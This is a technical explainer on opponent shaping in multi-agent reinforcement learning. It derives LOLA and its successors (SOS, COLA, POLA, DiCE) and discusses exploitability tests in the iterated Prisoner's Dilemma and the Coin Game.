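# Opponent-learning awareness and Advantage Alignment: training agents that cooperate without being exploited

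## Social dilemmas, policy gradients and what it means not to be exploited

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs ("agents") learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent that shapes its opponents chooses its own behaviour or learning updates to steer what the others learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the approach with a rule called LOLA. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) derived a rule that needs less computation. Both rules are meant to train agents that cooperate out of self-interest and that others cannot exploit. "Opponent" here means any other agent in the game, including one whose interests mostly match the agent's own.

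The methods address social dilemmas: games in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if all act so.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played once and repeatedly

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing the other's choice. Foerster and colleagues use these payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
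|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each payoff in the table is −1, plus 1 if the player defects, minus 2 if the other player defects. A player therefore scores 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but two players who reason this way get −2 each instead of the −1 they would get by both cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

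The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) repeats the round, so players can react to earlier moves. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives a payoff *t* rounds ahead a weight of γ to the power *t*, so later payoffs count less. Foerster and colleagues restrict the players to a memory of one round. Five probabilities of cooperating then describe a player completely, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. They justify the restriction with a proof by Press and Dyson that a player with a good strategy based on one-round memory can in effect force the whole game to be played as if both players had only that memory.

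Tit-for-tat is one such strategy: cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move. Against it, every defection gains 1 now and provokes one defection in the next round, which costs 2, discounted to 2γ. The net effect is 1 − 2γ. Because the payoffs simply add up, this holds for each defection separately, whether the player plans to defect once, every other round or forever. Cooperating in every round is therefore a best reply to tit-for-tat exactly when γ is at least 1/2. Comparing the two extreme plans gives the same answer:

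$$\underbrace{\frac{-1}{1-\gamma}}_{\text{always cooperate}} \;\ge\; \underbrace{\frac{-2\gamma}{1-\gamma}}_{\text{always defect}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma \ge \tfrac12 .$$

Foerster and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.96, so a player who defects against tit-for-tat gains 1 and then loses 1.92. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, in which both cooperate in every round and each receives −1 per round.

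Mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game at every discount factor. Against an opponent who always defects, defecting still gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating and does not change the opponent's later play. The repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, and we cannot predict from theory alone which one a pair of learning algorithms will reach.

### Policies, values and advantages

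A Markov game generalises this set-up. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, probabilities for the next state given the current state and all agents' actions, a reward for each agent, and a discount factor. In the one-round-memory IPD, the state is the last pair of moves. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern work, the policy is usually a neural network with parameters θ. Below, agent 1 takes action *a* and its opponent, agent 2, takes action *b*.

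An agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards over a game, and its value V(s) is the return it can expect from state *s* onward if both agents follow their current policies. The Q-value is the same expectation once the present actions are given:

$$Q^1(s,a,b) = r^1(s,a,b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^1(s')\right],$$

where *s′* is the next state. Subtracting the value gives the advantage, which measures how much better than expected the actions turned out:

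$$A^1(s,a,b) = Q^1(s,a,b) - V^1(s).$$

This is the joint-action advantage, since it depends on both agents' actions. Averaging it over the opponent's possible actions gives the own-action advantage, A¹(s,a), which measures whether the agent chose well without knowing the opponent's action.

The joint-action advantage and the own-action advantage can have opposite signs. Suppose both players in the IPD toss a fair coin every round to choose their actions. Each expects −1.5 per round, and their actions don't affect later rounds. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1, so its joint-action advantage is +0.5. Cooperating while the other defects gives −3, an advantage of −1.5. The opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so the own-action advantage of cooperating is −0.5, and that of defecting is +0.5. This difference matters later because Advantage Alignment uses the joint-action advantage.

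To improve a policy from experience, an agent can use the policy gradient, in the form known as REINFORCE. Duque and colleagues use a version equivalent to

$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V^1 = \sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)\cdot A^1(s_t,a_t,b_t)\right].$$

The agent plays some games, estimates the advantage at every step, and shifts its parameters so that actions with positive advantage become more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. The formula contains the joint-action advantage. Because the opponent draws *b* independently of *a* in each state, averaging over many games leaves only the own-action advantage.

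Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used policy gradient method that makes several updates from each batch of experience. For each action, it maximises the smaller of *rA* and clip(*r*, 1−ε, 1+ε)·*A*, where *r* is the action's new probability divided by its old one and *A* is its advantage. The objective therefore stops increasing once *r* rises above 1+ε when *A* is positive, or falls below 1−ε when *A* is negative.

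### Why a naive learner drifts to defection

A naive learner follows the gradient of its own return and treats the other agent's policy as fixed:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2),$$

with step size δ. This gradient does take account of how the opponent reacts during a game, but only under the policy the opponent has at present. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *p* after the agent has cooperated and with probability *q* after it has defected. By the arithmetic used for tit-for-tat, each defection changes the agent's return by

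$$1 - 2\gamma(p-q).$$

Defection gives a higher return unless *p* exceeds *q* by more than 1/(2γ), which is about 0.52 when γ is 0.96. A randomly initialised opponent hardly reciprocates, so *p* and *q* are usually close together and the gradient points towards defection. The opponent's gradient points the same way for the same reason. Both players defect more, and neither update tends to widen the gap between *p* and *q* enough to favour cooperation. A pair that happens to start out reciprocating strongly could follow the same gradient to cooperation, but pairs of naive learners mostly end in mutual defection, as experiments described later confirm.

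The naive gradient leaves out how an agent's policy affects what the other agent learns. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024), which presents a shaping method that preceded Advantage Alignment, describes this effect for two agents that start by acting at random. If one agent begins to defect more often after the other defects, it lowers the other's Q-value for defecting. If it cooperates after the other cooperates, it raises the other's Q-value for cooperating. The other agent learns from these changed values and cooperates more. The reciprocating agent gets this benefit only through a later change in θ₂, which the naive gradient holds constant and for which LOLA adds a term.

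Training both agents to maximize the sum of their rewards can also produce cooperation. Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) point out in *Best Response Shaping* that in the IPD, agents trained this way always cooperate. They reject this approach as a way to obtain reciprocity because they want a policy that gives a self-interested opponent a reason to cooperate. Unconditional cooperation gives no such reason, and an opponent who defects against it earns 0 every round.

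### The Coin Game

Most work on opponent shaping also uses the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich devised as a harder analogue of the IPD. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid, commonly three squares by three. A red or blue coin appears at a random position, and a new one appears when an agent takes it by moving onto its square. An agent gets 1 point for taking a coin of either colour. The other agent loses points if the coin is its colour, so cooperating means leaving the other agent's coins alone.

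The two main papers give different values for that penalty. Foerster and colleagues set it at 2, while Duque and colleagues describe it as 3. With a penalty of 2, two equally quick agents that grab every coin average zero, because each gains 0.5 points per coin from taking half of all coins and loses 2 points on the quarter of coins that are its own colour but go to the other agent. With a penalty of 3, the same agents average −0.25 per coin. The appendix by Duque and colleagues lists network sizes and learning rates for the game but no penalty, so it is unclear whether they changed the rules or misstated them. Under either value, two agents that take only their own colour average +0.5 per coin, so the dilemma is the same, but point scores from the two papers cannot safely be compared.

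The Coin Game is harder to learn than the IPD because cooperation and defection each take a sequence of actions. An agent has to learn to reach coins before it can learn which ones to leave, and punishing a theft takes several moves. The agents therefore need policies with memory, usually recurrent neural networks.

### Three tests of exploitability

Claims that an agent "cannot be exploited" rest on different experiments, and an agent can pass one and fail another. Duque and colleagues score trained policies against a fixed set of opponents, including one that always defects. *Best Response Shaping* trains an opponent to search for the most profitable reply to the agent's current policy. Foerster and colleagues test whether a more elaborate learning rule can profit from an agent that is still learning with LOLA.

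In the fixed-opponent test, researchers freeze a trained policy and score it against opponents that do not learn, usually Always Defect. Against Always Defect in the IPD, tit-for-tat loses 3 in the first round and 2 in each later round, while a player who always cooperates loses 3 every round. This test is not enough on its own, because permanent defection scores slightly better than tit-for-tat. Aghajohari and colleagues (*LOQA*) therefore also require trained agents to score well against each other. A policy like tit-for-tat meets both requirements, whereas Always Defect fails the *LOQA* requirement and Always Cooperate fails the fixed-opponent test.

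The test is weak because the opponents on the list may not be the dangerous ones. For example, a player who defects only after two defections in a row loses 3 in each of the first two rounds against Always Defect, then plays as tit-for-tat would. But an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers the punishment. That opponent averages −0.5 per round, compared with −1 for cooperating every round, while the victim averages −2.

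In the trained-exploiter test, which is meant to find such opponents, the policy stays frozen while an opponent learns, or searches for, whatever earns it the most. Aghajohari and colleagues ran both kinds of test in the Coin Game on their own Best Response Shaping agents and on agents trained with POLA, a refinement of LOLA. Against Always Defect, the POLA agents averaged −0.03, the Best Response Shaping agents −0.11, and an agent that never retaliates −0.31, so POLA was the hardest to exploit by that measure. They then used a tree-search opponent, which approximates a best reply by playing out possible continuations against the frozen policy before each move. This opponent cooperated with the Best Response Shaping agents, but it defected against the POLA agents and earned more than it would have by cooperating throughout. The ranking therefore reversed when the opponent could adapt, although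 the comparison comes from the developers of one of the two methods and rests on six training runs of POLA and three of their own method.

Game theorists have a standard measure for what such an exploiter can gain. In the form that *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives, the exploitability of a set of strategies is the average amount that each player could add to its payoff by switching to a best reply while the others stay put:

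$$e(\pi)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal N|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal N}\left[\max_{\pi_i'}u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)\right].$$

Here 𝒩 is the set of players and *u* is a player's expected payoff. The measure is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In a social dilemma, low exploitability is not evidence of cooperation, because two players who always defect also score zero. In a zero-sum game an exploiter's gain equals its victim's loss, but in the IPD a player who defects instead of cooperating against an unconditional cooperator gains 1 per round, while the cooperator loses 2.

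Both of these tests freeze the agent. In the learning-rule test, both sides keep learning, and one tries to profit from how the other updates. Suppose a naive learner has almost settled on Always Defect. If it is frozen, it is safe, because no opponent can get appreciably more than −2 per round from it. But suppose it keeps learning against an opponent who cooperates 60% of the time after the learner cooperates and never after it defects. That gap of 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.52, so the learner's gradient leads it to cooperate. The learner's return improves at every step, but it ends up with about −1.8 per round while the opponent gets −0.6, so most of the benefit goes to the opponent.

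An opponent that also changes its policy as it goes can do more than this. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained an update rule to maximise an agent's reward over a long series of IPD matches, then tested it against a naive learner. Both players began by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and its opponent in 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the series with the opponent frozen at its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The opponent had therefore extracted the cooperation through the sequence of changes that led to its final policy, and a test against frozen policies would have missed this exploitation.

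Theoretical work points the same way. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes an algorithm that keeps refining its solution while it plays and draws every move from a provably optimal strategy, yet can be highly exploitable over repeated play. *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023) cites a proof by Deng and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, a player facing a no-regret learner can secure at least what it would get by committing to a strategy in advance and letting the learner reply. A no-regret learner is one whose average payoff comes to match that of the best single action in hindsight. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the guarantee is no better than the payoff from mutual defection, because the best reply to any commitment is to defect. Commitment helps in the repeated game, where a player who could commit to the 60% policy above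 would get −0.6 against an opponent that replied optimally.

Foerster and colleagues found no gain from using a higher-order version of LOLA against LOLA itself. But they left open whether LOLA could be exploited, because they had tested it only against other gradient-based learning rules, and an adversary could instead search globally for ways to exploit a LOLA learner.

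## How LOLA adds the opponent's learning step to the gradient

A naive learner improves its return against the opponent's present policy. A LOLA agent improves the return it expects once the opponent has made its next update. If Δθ₂ is that update, the agent's objective changes from V¹(θ₁, θ₂) to V¹(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). Foerster and colleagues take the opponent to be a naive learner, which gives

$$\Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_2V^2(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

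Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, and η, the look-ahead rate, is the step size that agent 1 assumes agent 2 uses. Because V² depends on θ₁ as well as θ₂, agent 1 can change this update by changing its own policy, and LOLA calculates which changes benefit agent 1.

### The derivation

For a small update, a first-order expansion gives the resulting change in agent 1's return as

$$\eta\,(\nabla_2V^2)^\top\,\nabla_2V^1.$$

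This term, which LOLA adds to V¹, measures how much the opponent's step helps or hurts agent 1. It is a product of two factors, the step itself and agent 1's sensitivity to it, and both depend on θ₁. By the product rule, differentiating with respect to θ₁ therefore produces two corrections to the naive gradient:

$$\nabla_1V^1\;+\;\underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2V^1)\,\nabla_2V^2}_{\text{adapts to the step}}\;+\;\underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2)\,\nabla_2V^1}_{\text{shapes the step}}.$$

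Each mixed derivative ∇₁∇₂V is a matrix with one row for every parameter of agent 1 and one column for every parameter of agent 2.

The adapting term takes the opponent's step as fixed and moves agent 1 towards a policy that will earn a higher return after it. The shaping term moves agent 1 to change that step in its own favour. In this term, ∇₂V¹ gives the changes in agent 2's policy that would benefit agent 1, and ∇₁∇₂V² gives how each of agent 1's parameters affects agent 2's incentive to make those changes.

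Foerster and colleagues keep only the shaping term, on the grounds that influencing the opponent's learning is the purpose of the method, and they leave the effect of the other term to future work. With step size δ, the LOLA rule is

$$\theta_1\leftarrow\theta_1+\delta\left[\nabla_1V^1+\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2)\,\nabla_2V^1\right].$$

An agent that keeps only the adapting term follows a rule that Zhang and Lesser published in 2010. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues named this rule LookAhead in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018). Pairs of LookAhead agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), so predicting the opponent's next step is not enough to produce cooperation.

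Later papers use the name LOLA for slightly different rules. Letcher and colleagues keep both corrections. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) also study an "exact" version, which skips the expansion and differentiates V¹(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) directly. They found that the exact version and the expansion led to different outcomes in only one game, Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each prefers that the other swerve. At high look-ahead rates, agents using the exact version learned to swerve, while those using the expansion learned to crash.

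### A worked example

The following game is made up for illustration and comes from none of the papers. In each round, agent 2 first decides whether to cooperate, and does so with probability *y*. If it cooperates, agent 1 reciprocates with probability *x*. Cooperating costs an agent *c* and gives the other agent *b*, which is larger than *c*. The expected payoffs per round are

$$V^1=by-cxy,\qquad V^2=bxy-cy.$$

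Let *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *x* = *y* = 0.5, and let each agent adjust its probability directly. Agent 1's naive gradient is −*cy* = −0.5, because returning a favour lowers its payoff and brings nothing back under agent 2's current policy. A naive agent 1 therefore reciprocates less and less.

For the shaping term, agent 1 needs two numbers. Its gain from more cooperation by agent 2 is ∇₂V¹ = *b* − *cx* = 1.5. The effect of its own reciprocity on agent 2's incentive to cooperate is ∇₁∇₂V² = *b* = 2. The correction is their product times η, or 3η, and the full LOLA gradient is

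$$-0.5+3\eta.$$

Reciprocity rises once η exceeds 1/6. Agent 2's gradient is *bx* − *c*, so agent 2 gains by cooperating once *x* exceeds *c*/*b*, which is 1/2 here. The game starts at that value, so any rise in *x* gives agent 2 a reason to cooperate more.

The LookAhead correction in this game is −η*c*(*bx* − *c*), which is zero at the starting point and negative when *x* exceeds 1/2. When agent 2 is about to cooperate more often, agent 1 will have more favours to return, so LookAhead reduces the rate at which agent 1 returns them, although raising it would keep agent 2 cooperating.

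Suppose now that the two agents continue in small steps from the same starting point, agent 1 with LOLA and agent 2 as a naive learner. Where they end up depends on η:

| Look-ahead rate η | Final *x* | Final *y* | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

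Up to η = 1/3, agent 1 ends up reciprocating just often enough to leave agent 2 indifferent, and it keeps the entire gain from cooperation. At higher values of η, it reciprocates more often than it needs to, which lowers its own payoff, and from η = 0.5 upward the two agents share the gain equally. LOLA contains no term for fairness or for the opponent's welfare. In this game, how the agents divide the gain depends on the η that the experimenter chooses.

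### Estimating the correction from play

In the IPD with one round of memory, an agent can calculate V¹, V² and all their derivatives exactly from the ten probabilities that describe the two players. In larger games it has to estimate them from sampled episodes. Foerster and colleagues call this version LOLA-PG, for policy gradient.

The estimate rests on the fact that the agents choose their actions independently in each state. The probability of a whole episode is then a product of agent 1's action probabilities, agent 2's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Differentiating with respect to θ₁ affects only the first group and differentiating with respect to θ₂ only the second, which leads to

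$$\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r^2_t\left(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_1\log\pi^1(a_l\mid s_l)\right)\left(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_2\log\pi^2(b_l\mid s_l)\right)^{\!\top}\right],$$

where *r*² is agent 2's reward (the 2 is a label, not a square). The sums stop at *t* because a reward cannot depend on later actions. An entry of the matrix is large when agent 2's rewards tend to be high in episodes where both agents took the actions that the two parameters favour. If agent 2 does well when it cooperates and agent 1 then reciprocates, the estimate picks up the link between agent 1's reciprocity and agent 2's incentive to cooperate.

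For two neural networks this matrix would be very large, but an agent never has to construct it, because it needs only the matrix's product with the vector ∇₂V¹. It can multiply the second sum by that vector first, which leaves a single number for each reward. Noise is a more serious problem. The formula multiplies the reward at step *t* by every pairing of an earlier action of agent 1 with an earlier action of agent 2, and the number of pairings grows with the square of the episode's length. Most pairings have little to do with the reward. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes for each update.

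LOLA-PG also requires agent 1 to know θ₂, which an adversary would hardly reveal. Foerster and colleagues therefore add opponent modelling: agent 1 watches the opponent play and fits a policy of its own to the observed actions by maximum likelihood,

$$\hat\theta_2=\arg\max_{\theta}\sum_t\log\pi_{\theta}(b_t\mid s_t).$$

Agent 1 refits the model as new episodes come in, because the opponent keeps learning, and uses the fitted parameters in place of the real ones. The fitted parameters will not match the real ones even if the model predicts every action correctly. In a neural network, for instance, reordering the hidden units changes the list of parameters but not the behaviour. Using the fitted parameters made the gradients noisier and more biased, which weakened cooperation in the Coin Game. Opponent modelling replaces only θ₂, so agent 1 must still know the opponent's rewards, which appear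 in the formula above, and guess how the opponent learns.

The usual policy gradient objective treats sampled returns as constants, so applying automatic differentiation to it twice gives a second derivative with missing terms. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) multiplies each reward by a factor that always equals 1 but whose derivative supplies the missing terms, which makes derivatives of any order correct on average.

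With DiCE, an agent can drop the first-order expansion, simulate several of the opponent's learning steps and differentiate through all of them. This version, LOLA-DiCE, keeps the adapting term as well as the shaping term. In the IPD it reached cooperation with batches of 64 episodes, while the original LOLA did not learn stably at that batch size, although the comparison covers only five runs. DiCE's derivative estimates are correct on average, but individual estimates can be imprecise. With 100,000 samples from the IPD, they had a correlation of 0.999 with the true first derivatives and 0.97 with the true second derivatives. The policies in that test had five parameters per player, far fewer than a neural network has.

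Researchers still use this technique. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) pairs ordinary learners with "manipulator" agents, which use a later variant called Loaded DiCE to differentiate through the learners' next update.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) names three limitations of LOLA: it requires knowledge of the opponent's learning rule, it depends on noisy higher-order derivatives, and it accounts for only immediate effects on the opponent's updates. Another family of methods avoids all three by meta-learning. In M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), each full game counts as a single move in a longer game, and the agent learns by trial and error to play that longer game against a learning opponent. Follow-up work on LOLA itself mostly addressed other defects.

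### Leaving a stable equilibrium

Two LOLA agents can start from an outcome that neither has any reason to leave, and still move to one that is worse for both. Letcher and colleagues show this with the Tandem game. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push the pedals with forces *x* and *y*. Their efforts should cancel out, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Written as returns, the game is

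$$V^1=2x-(x+y)^2,\qquad V^2=2y-(x+y)^2.$$

Each rider's naive gradient is 2 − 2(*x* + *y*), which is zero whenever *x* + *y* = 1. At any such point the two returns add up to zero. But agent 1 would gain if agent 2 pedalled less hard, and by pedalling harder itself it gives agent 2 a reason to do so. The shaping term therefore pushes *x* upwards by 4η. Agent 2's calculation is identical, so both pedal harder and neither gives way. With both correction terms, they come to rest where

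$$x+y=\frac{1-2\eta}{1-4\eta}.$$

For η = 0.1, the resting point is 4/3, and the riders average −4/9 each instead of 0. The original LOLA drops the adapting term, which moves the resting point to 1/(1 − 2η), or 1.25, so the riders still average less than 0. Letcher and colleagues state that LOLA reaches a worse outcome for any value of η. Their formula supports this only for η below 1/4, because at and above that value the updates diverge and there is no resting point to compare.

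The cause is general. At a fixed point, each agent's own gradient, ∇₁V¹ or ∇₂V², is zero. The adapting term contains ∇₂V², so it is zero too. The shaping term contains ∇₂V¹, the effect of agent 2's policy on agent 1's return, which usually need not be zero.

Letcher and colleagues' repair, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), adds the shaping term to the LookAhead gradient with a weight *p* between 0 and 1:

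$$\text{SOS step}=g+p\,h,$$

where *g* stacks the LookAhead gradients of all agents and *h* stacks their shaping terms. At every update the algorithm calculates two limits on *p* and uses the smaller:

- If *h* points against *g*, the first limit is the smaller of 1 and *a*‖*g*‖²/|*g*·*h*|, with *a* a constant between 0 and 1. Shaping can then slow the movement along *g* but cannot reverse it. If *h* does not point against *g*, this limit is 1.
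- If the naive gradient has become shorter than a small constant, the second limit is the square of its length, so that shaping fades out near a fixed point. Otherwise this limit is 1 too.

In the Tandem game, SOS reduces *p* as the riders approach *x* + *y* = 1, and they stay there. Letcher and colleagues also prove three properties of SOS for sufficiently small step sizes. If it converges, it converges to a fixed point. If it starts close enough to a stable fixed point, it converges to that point. If it starts at a random point near a strict saddle (a fixed point that is unstable in at least one direction), it almost surely does not converge to the saddle. A fixed point is stable if it meets a condition on the game's second derivatives that generalises the idea of a local optimum to several agents with different objectives.

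The proofs require exact derivatives and that all agents follow SOS, and they do not guarantee cooperation. LookAhead has the same local convergence guarantee, but its agents mostly defect in the IPD, while SOS agents mostly learn tit-for-tat. The cooperation therefore comes from the shaping term, which SOS limits near fixed points to guarantee local convergence.

### Assuming that the other agent is naive

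LOLA predicts the opponent's step correctly only if the opponent is a naive learner with the assumed step size. When two LOLA agents train together, each wrongly predicts that the other will take a naive step. Several researchers suspected that this mistake also drove LOLA agents away from stable fixed points.

An obvious remedy is to raise the order of the prediction. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its opponent uses ordinary LOLA, a third-order agent assumes a second-order opponent, and so on. If *h*ⁿ is the update at order *n*, with order 0 the naive step, then

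$$h_1^{n+1}=\eta\,\nabla_1V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2+h_2^n).$$

Willi and colleagues prove that if these updates and their derivatives converge as *n* grows, the limit is consistent, meaning that each agent correctly predicts the other's update. But the updates need not converge. Willi and colleagues show that in the Tandem game with η = 1, the update of order *n* is 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + *x* + *y*). At a stable fixed point, where *x* + *y* = 1, the updates of orders 0 to 3 are therefore 0, 4, 12 and 28. Each additional order also requires a further derivative, and even second derivatives are a burden to compute.

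Whether higher orders help depends on the look-ahead rate η. Willi and colleagues measured the squared inconsistency of the updates, averaged over 1,000 random points in the Tandem game. Between LOLA and sixth order, it fell from 0.08 to 0.000002 at η = 0.1 but rose from 128 to 131,072 at η = 1.

Their own method, Consistent LOLA or COLA, looks for a consistent pair of updates directly. Two functions *f*₁ and *f*₂, which take both agents' parameters and return an update for each agent, are consistent if

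$$f_1=\eta\,\nabla_1V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2+f_2),\qquad f_2=\eta\,\nabla_2V^2(\theta_1+f_1,\theta_2).$$

COLA represents the two functions as neural networks and trains them to reduce the difference between the two sides of each equation at randomly sampled parameters. Once the networks have converged, their outputs are used to update the agents. COLA needs no derivatives beyond the second. In the Tandem game, it found almost perfectly consistent updates even at η = 1, where higher-order LOLA diverges.

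Willi and colleagues prove that consistent updates can still move agents away from stable fixed points. In one solution for the Tandem game at η = 1, both riders change their force by 1 − (*x* + *y*)/2. Substituting this into the equations shows that each rider predicts the other correctly. Yet the updates are zero only at *x* + *y* = 2, where the riders average −2 each instead of 0. Correct predictions do not remove each agent's incentive to push the other. SOS limits that incentive, so it does more than compensate for bad predictions.

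COLA does have an advantage at high look-ahead rates η. In a zero-sum game with payoffs *xy* and −*xy*, LOLA and SOS diverge at every η above 1, whereas any linear solution of the consistency equations converges at every η, and converges faster as η grows.

The evidence from the IPD is less clear. At a look-ahead rate of 0.03, all the methods Willi and colleagues compared ended in defection. At a rate of 1, COLA agents earned nearly the best possible total. Willi and colleagues write in their introduction that COLA does not find tit-for-tat, but in their results section they describe the learned strategy as a noisy version of it. The updates were also much less consistent in the IPD than in the simpler games. They left larger games, deep reinforcement learning and games with more than two players to future work.

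### Depending on how the policy is written down

LOLA's result depends on how the agents parameterize their policies, and the same policy can be parameterized in many ways. For example, a probability of 0.5 can also be written as a log-odds of 0, and a neural network can produce the same behaviour with many different sets of weights.

In the worked example, suppose that the agents adjust the log-odds of *x* and *y* instead of the probabilities, as is usual with neural network policies. At a probability of 0.5, the derivative of the probability with respect to its log-odds is 0.25. Agent 1's naive gradient becomes −0.125 and the shaping correction becomes about 0.047η, so the threshold for η rises from 1/6 to 8/3. With η = 1, reciprocity rises if the agents adjust probabilities but falls if they adjust log-odds, although the game and the policies are the same.

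In this example a larger η would solve the problem, but with several parameters there may be no suitable value. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) took the five log-odds of an IPD player and subtracted double the value of one from each of the other four. The player could still represent all the same policies, but LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat. They also gave two neural networks with the same architecture different weights that produced the same policy. After one LOLA update, the two policies differed widely.

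This is a serious defect for opponent modelling. An agent that infers its opponent's policy from behaviour has to choose parameters for its model, and two models that predict identical behaviour can lead to different LOLA updates. The agent cannot tell from its observations which model to use.

Zhao and colleagues' solution starts from another way of describing an ordinary gradient step. Such a step maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty on the squared distance that the parameters move. Their method, proximal LOLA or POLA, uses the objective itself in place of the approximation and penalises the change in behaviour instead of the change in parameters. Agent 1 chooses

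$$\theta_1'=\arg\max_{\theta}\left[V^1(\theta,\theta_2'(\theta))-\beta_{\text{out}}\,D(\pi_{\theta_1}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta})\right],$$

and predicts that agent 2 will respond with

$$\theta_2'(\theta)=\arg\max_{\phi}\left[V^2(\theta,\phi)-\beta_{\text{in}}\,D(\pi_{\theta_2}\,\|\,\pi_{\phi})\right].$$

*D* measures how much two policies differ in their action probabilities, and the two constants β set the strength of the penalties. As in LOLA, the predicted response depends on agent 1's choice, so agent 1 still shapes its opponent.

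Every term in the two formulas depends on the parameters only through the policies they produce. Zhao and colleagues use this to prove that agents with equivalent policies remain equivalent after a POLA update, even if their parameters differ. The proof requires each maximisation to have a single solution. Neural networks don't meet this condition, because different weights can give the same policy. Zhao and colleagues say this is not a problem in practice, since their algorithms only approximate the maximisation with a series of gradient steps.

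Outer POLA, an approximation for games with exact returns, still predicts agent 2's response with a plain gradient step and applies the new penalty only to agent 1's update. For games that require sampling, POLA-DiCE takes *M* gradient steps for agent 1 and simulates *K* steps for agent 2 within each one. Every step needs fresh simulated episodes, so one update uses *M*(*K* + 1) batches. With *M* = 1 and no penalties, the method reduces to LOLA-DiCE. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues gave the agents full knowledge of the environment's rules to run these simulations.

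The practical versions of POLA are only approximately independent of how the policies are parameterized. The approximation was close in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, where two networks that started with equal policies still had similar policies after an outer POLA update. POLA agents also learned reciprocity more reliably than LOLA agents when both used neural networks. But POLA does not make the agents' predictions about each other consistent, and COLA's updates still depend on the parameterization. Zhao and colleagues suggested combining POLA with COLA or SOS as future work.

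### Shaping beliefs instead of parameters

LOLA and its corrected versions all differentiate through a predicted change in the opponent's policy, which may have thousands of parameters or more. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) introduces D-BOS, a method that instead differentiates through a change in the opponent's beliefs. D-BOS is for hidden-role games such as Avalon, in which spies pose as loyal players and the others try to identify them.

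An observer in such a game has a probability *b*(*z*) for each role *z* that the agent might have. After seeing the agent take action *a*, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(z)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,z)\,b_t(z)}{\sum_{z'}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,z')\,b_t(z')},$$

where *o* is what the agent can see, according to the observer. The new belief depends smoothly on the agent's policy, so the agent can calculate how a change in θ would affect it. D-BOS applies the rule over *k* successive moves and uses a learned value function to estimate what the resulting beliefs are worth to the agent. It then adds the gradient of that estimate to an ordinary PPO update. The task's rewards decide whether the agent hides its role or reveals it.

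Sane and colleagues show that D-BOS and LOLA are instances of one scheme. In both, the opponent has an internal state that changes by a differentiable rule, and the shaping term is the effect of the agent's parameters on that state multiplied by the effect of the state on the agent's return. In LOLA, the state is θ₂ and the rule is a naive gradient step, so the shaping term contains mixed second derivatives. D-BOS needs only first derivatives because its state is a belief updated by Bayes' rule. This belief has one number fewer than there are roles, which is small enough for an agent to track several observers at once.

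The saving depends on a different assumption about the opponent. In the formal argument, observers react to their beliefs in a fixed way, and the agent influences them only through those beliefs. D-BOS therefore shapes what others infer during a game, whereas LOLA shapes how their policies change from one update to the next. The agent must also estimate what each observer sees, and its predictions can become less accurate as it looks further ahead. Sane and colleagues prove that an error of at most ε per move in the log-probabilities of actions can produce an error of up to 2*k*ε in the predicted belief after *k* moves.

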